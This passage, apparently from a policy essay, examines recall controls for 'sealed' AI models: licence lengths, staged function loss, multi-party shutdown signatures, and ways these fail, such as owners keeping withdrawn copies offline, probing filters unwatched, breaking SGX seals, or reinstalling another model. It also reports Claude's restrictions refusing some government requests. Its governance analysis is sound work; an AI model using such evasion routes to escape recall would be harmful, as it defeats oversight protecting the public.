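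|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Every minute | 29 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 72 hours | Every hour | 71 hours | 72 hours | 1 hour |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | 30 days | 1 day |

A longer licence lets a site keep using the model through a longer outage, but it delays the recall of offline copies by the same amount. More frequent renewal speeds up the recall of connected copies but does not affect copies that are already offline.

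To choose a licence length, a hospital could start with the longest disconnection it expects. The 2025 blackout in Spain lasted 16 hours, which a 24-hour licence would cover with at least seven hours to spare.

Slow recall matters less if few copies are offline. Suppose a developer withdraws a model when 1% of its 10,000 copies are disconnected. With the 72-hour licence, 9,900 copies stop within an hour and the other 100 within three days. In the earlier open-weight example, 38% of copies still had the fault after 30 days. The main concern is owners who disconnect on purpose to keep misusing the model, but under this licence they can do so for three days at most.

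The one-hour figure applies only if the developer sends an order to stop. If the developer only refuses to renew the licence, even a connected copy runs until the licence expires. Either way, a 72-hour licence would have given customers little protection from the 18-day withdrawal in June 2026. Sealed models protect customers much better against outages than against a developer or government that wants to end access.

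### Reducing functions before stopping

A licence can ease this trade-off by removing functions in stages. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that a machine lose some capabilities, rather than shut down, when it misses a check-in.

Suppose a sealed model keeps all its functions for 24 hours after its last renewal. For the rest of a 30-day licence, it can still summarize and draft text, but it can't write code or operate other software. If a hospital renewed hourly and then lost its connection, it would have the full service for at least 23 more hours and help with its notes for almost 30 days. Someone who kept a withdrawn copy offline could use it to write malicious code for no more than 24 hours.

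This works for the hospital because the functions it needs most are not the most dangerous ones. But a security team would lose the functions it needs during an attack. The filters also have to recognize forbidden requests, and an owner with an offline copy could search for ways past them for a month with nobody watching.

Slowing the model down is a cruder approach. Ansari describes a proposal from the research institute RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A reserve that handles 500 requests an hour would then handle five, which is almost as bad as none, but a hacker could still finish a one-hour task in about four days.

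### What web certificates show about expiry

Websites face a similar problem. A browser trusts a site because the site presents a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. The certificate expires on a set date, but if someone steals its secret key, the authority can revoke it early, and the browser can check whether it has been revoked.

The check often fails for innocent reasons, such as an overloaded server. Browsers have usually loaded the site anyway, since refusing would make a large part of the web unreliable. But an attacker who controls the user's connection can block the check too, so revocation may fail during an attack, when it is needed.

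The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. In March 2026 the maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200, and it is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. Certificates that last a week or less don't need to support revocation. A certificate still expires if an attacker blocks the message revoking it.

A developer of sealed models should choose a licence short enough that it could accept the model running until the licence expires, even if no stop order ever arrives. Short licences are practical only if machines renew them automatically, as many websites now do with their certificates. Expiry is harder to enforce on a sealed model than on a website's certificate, because the customer owns the machine that checks the licence, while a website's owner doesn't control the browsers that check its certificate.

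### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some customers will reject any remote stop, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

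On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

The department based its case for the label on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Michael warned of a possible shutdown during a military operation. A later court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, adds that Anthropic might disable Claude if it thought the military was crossing the company's "red lines".

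Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no such control over Claude in classified military networks, Newsday reported. The memo had also raised the worry that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, but a model in use doesn't change by itself.

As another reason for concern, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This would have been a rule in a contract, with no technical means of enforcing it. Still, an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier for permission.

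In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The appeals court in Washington sided with the department in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude.

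The department's wider objection applies even if there is no secret switch. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This argument applies more strongly to a time-limited licence than it did to Claude Gov, because the supplier really could let the licence expire during a war. A company that hopes to sell to the military therefore has a good commercial reason to leave the licence out.

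If the model can't be stopped remotely, oversight rests with the customer. The department can catch an officer who breaks its rules, but nobody outside it can stop misuse that its leaders approve.

A hospital or bank might accept a shutdown mechanism that the developer couldn't use alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that stopping a chip should require cryptographic signatures from several parties, and licence renewals could work the same way. Suppose a renewal needs two signatures from among the developer, the hospital's security office and an independent auditor. The developer can't end the service alone, but the developer and auditor can end it together, even if the hospital objects. If a renewal needs $k$ signatures out of $n$, the model stops only if at least $n - k + 1$ parties refuse to sign. Requiring all three signatures would let any one party stop the model, but the licence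 could then lapse because one office was closed.

### Broken seals and misused stops

Older chips that lack the necessary features are a minor problem for sealed models, because the developer can refuse to release the key to a machine that can't attest, but they are a serious problem for plans to license chips, since owners could keep using the old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that governments phased out leaded petrol over several years by setting stricter standards for new production. But unlike an old car, which doesn't pollute more as technology improves, an old chip may be able to run more dangerous models each year as developers make small models more capable.

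The protection can also fail. Google's connected version uses Intel's SGX technology for attestation, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on SGX, such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a government could not afford to take apart thousands of chips one at a time.

That is a good argument for limits on computing power, but a much weaker one for sealed weights. An attacker needs to open only one server to get the weights, and the stolen copy would then run anywhere without a licence. A developer should therefore be cautious about delivering a sealed model that it considers too dangerous to publish, and should deliver it only to customers it has vetted.

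An attacker who took over the renewal system could stop every customer's model at once. Solar inverters with remote controls already carry this risk. An attacker who only blocked renewals would be less of a threat, because customers would have at least $L - r$ hours to restore the connection.

Governments could also abuse a stop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that they might use controls on chips to suppress research or help favoured companies. Besides multiple signatures, it recommends a tamper-evident public record of every intervention, rules that lapse unless lawmakers renew them, and a formal role for civil society groups. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote shutdown anyway, because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else. A public record would expose abuse but would not restore service to a country whose chips had stopped.

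### Open weights outside the seal

A criminal who wants to avoid all these controls can download an open-weight model. Two papers from 2026 draw almost opposite lessons from this.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative shifts the risk to where it is harder to see. Users may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips. Countries without powerful data centres would also become more dependent on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the graphics chips needed for AI. The paper proposes keeping open models available on chips that can prove they follow agreed rules.

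The paper's evidence for this shift is suggestive at best. In one survey it cites, 69% of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around their employers' bans, but most such tools are probably central services, whose providers can still see the requests. The paper also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which proves that some buyers evade export controls, but not that the controls made AI use as a whole harder to see.

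One of the paper's own rules also conflicts with openness. It would tie the most capable models to particular approved machines so that nobody could copy them without permission. The models would then be sealed and no longer open-weight.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries more about decisions that nobody can reverse. If governments one day decide that they need to restrain AI, it may be too late. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once someone publishes the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Even if its developer kept the weights private and later deleted them, other countries could not verify that every copy was gone.

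Sealing partly solves the problem of deletion. When a licence expires and the machine erases the key, the encrypted copy is useless even if nobody deletes the file. But this depends on the seal holding and on the developer destroying its own copies, and Barnett thinks outsiders can't check whether the developer has done so.

Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can monitor. This conflicts with putting sealed models on customers' premises. If 1,250 hospitals each bought an eight-chip server, together they would own 10,000 chips, the lower end of Barnett's range for training a leading model. Training such a model across so many buildings would be hard, but Barnett lists better methods for doing so among the developments that could weaken government control.

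Sealing the model also doesn't restrict what else the server can run. If the developer withdraws the licence, the customer may be able to erase the software and install GLM-5.2, which fits on the same eight chips and has a licence that never needs renewing.
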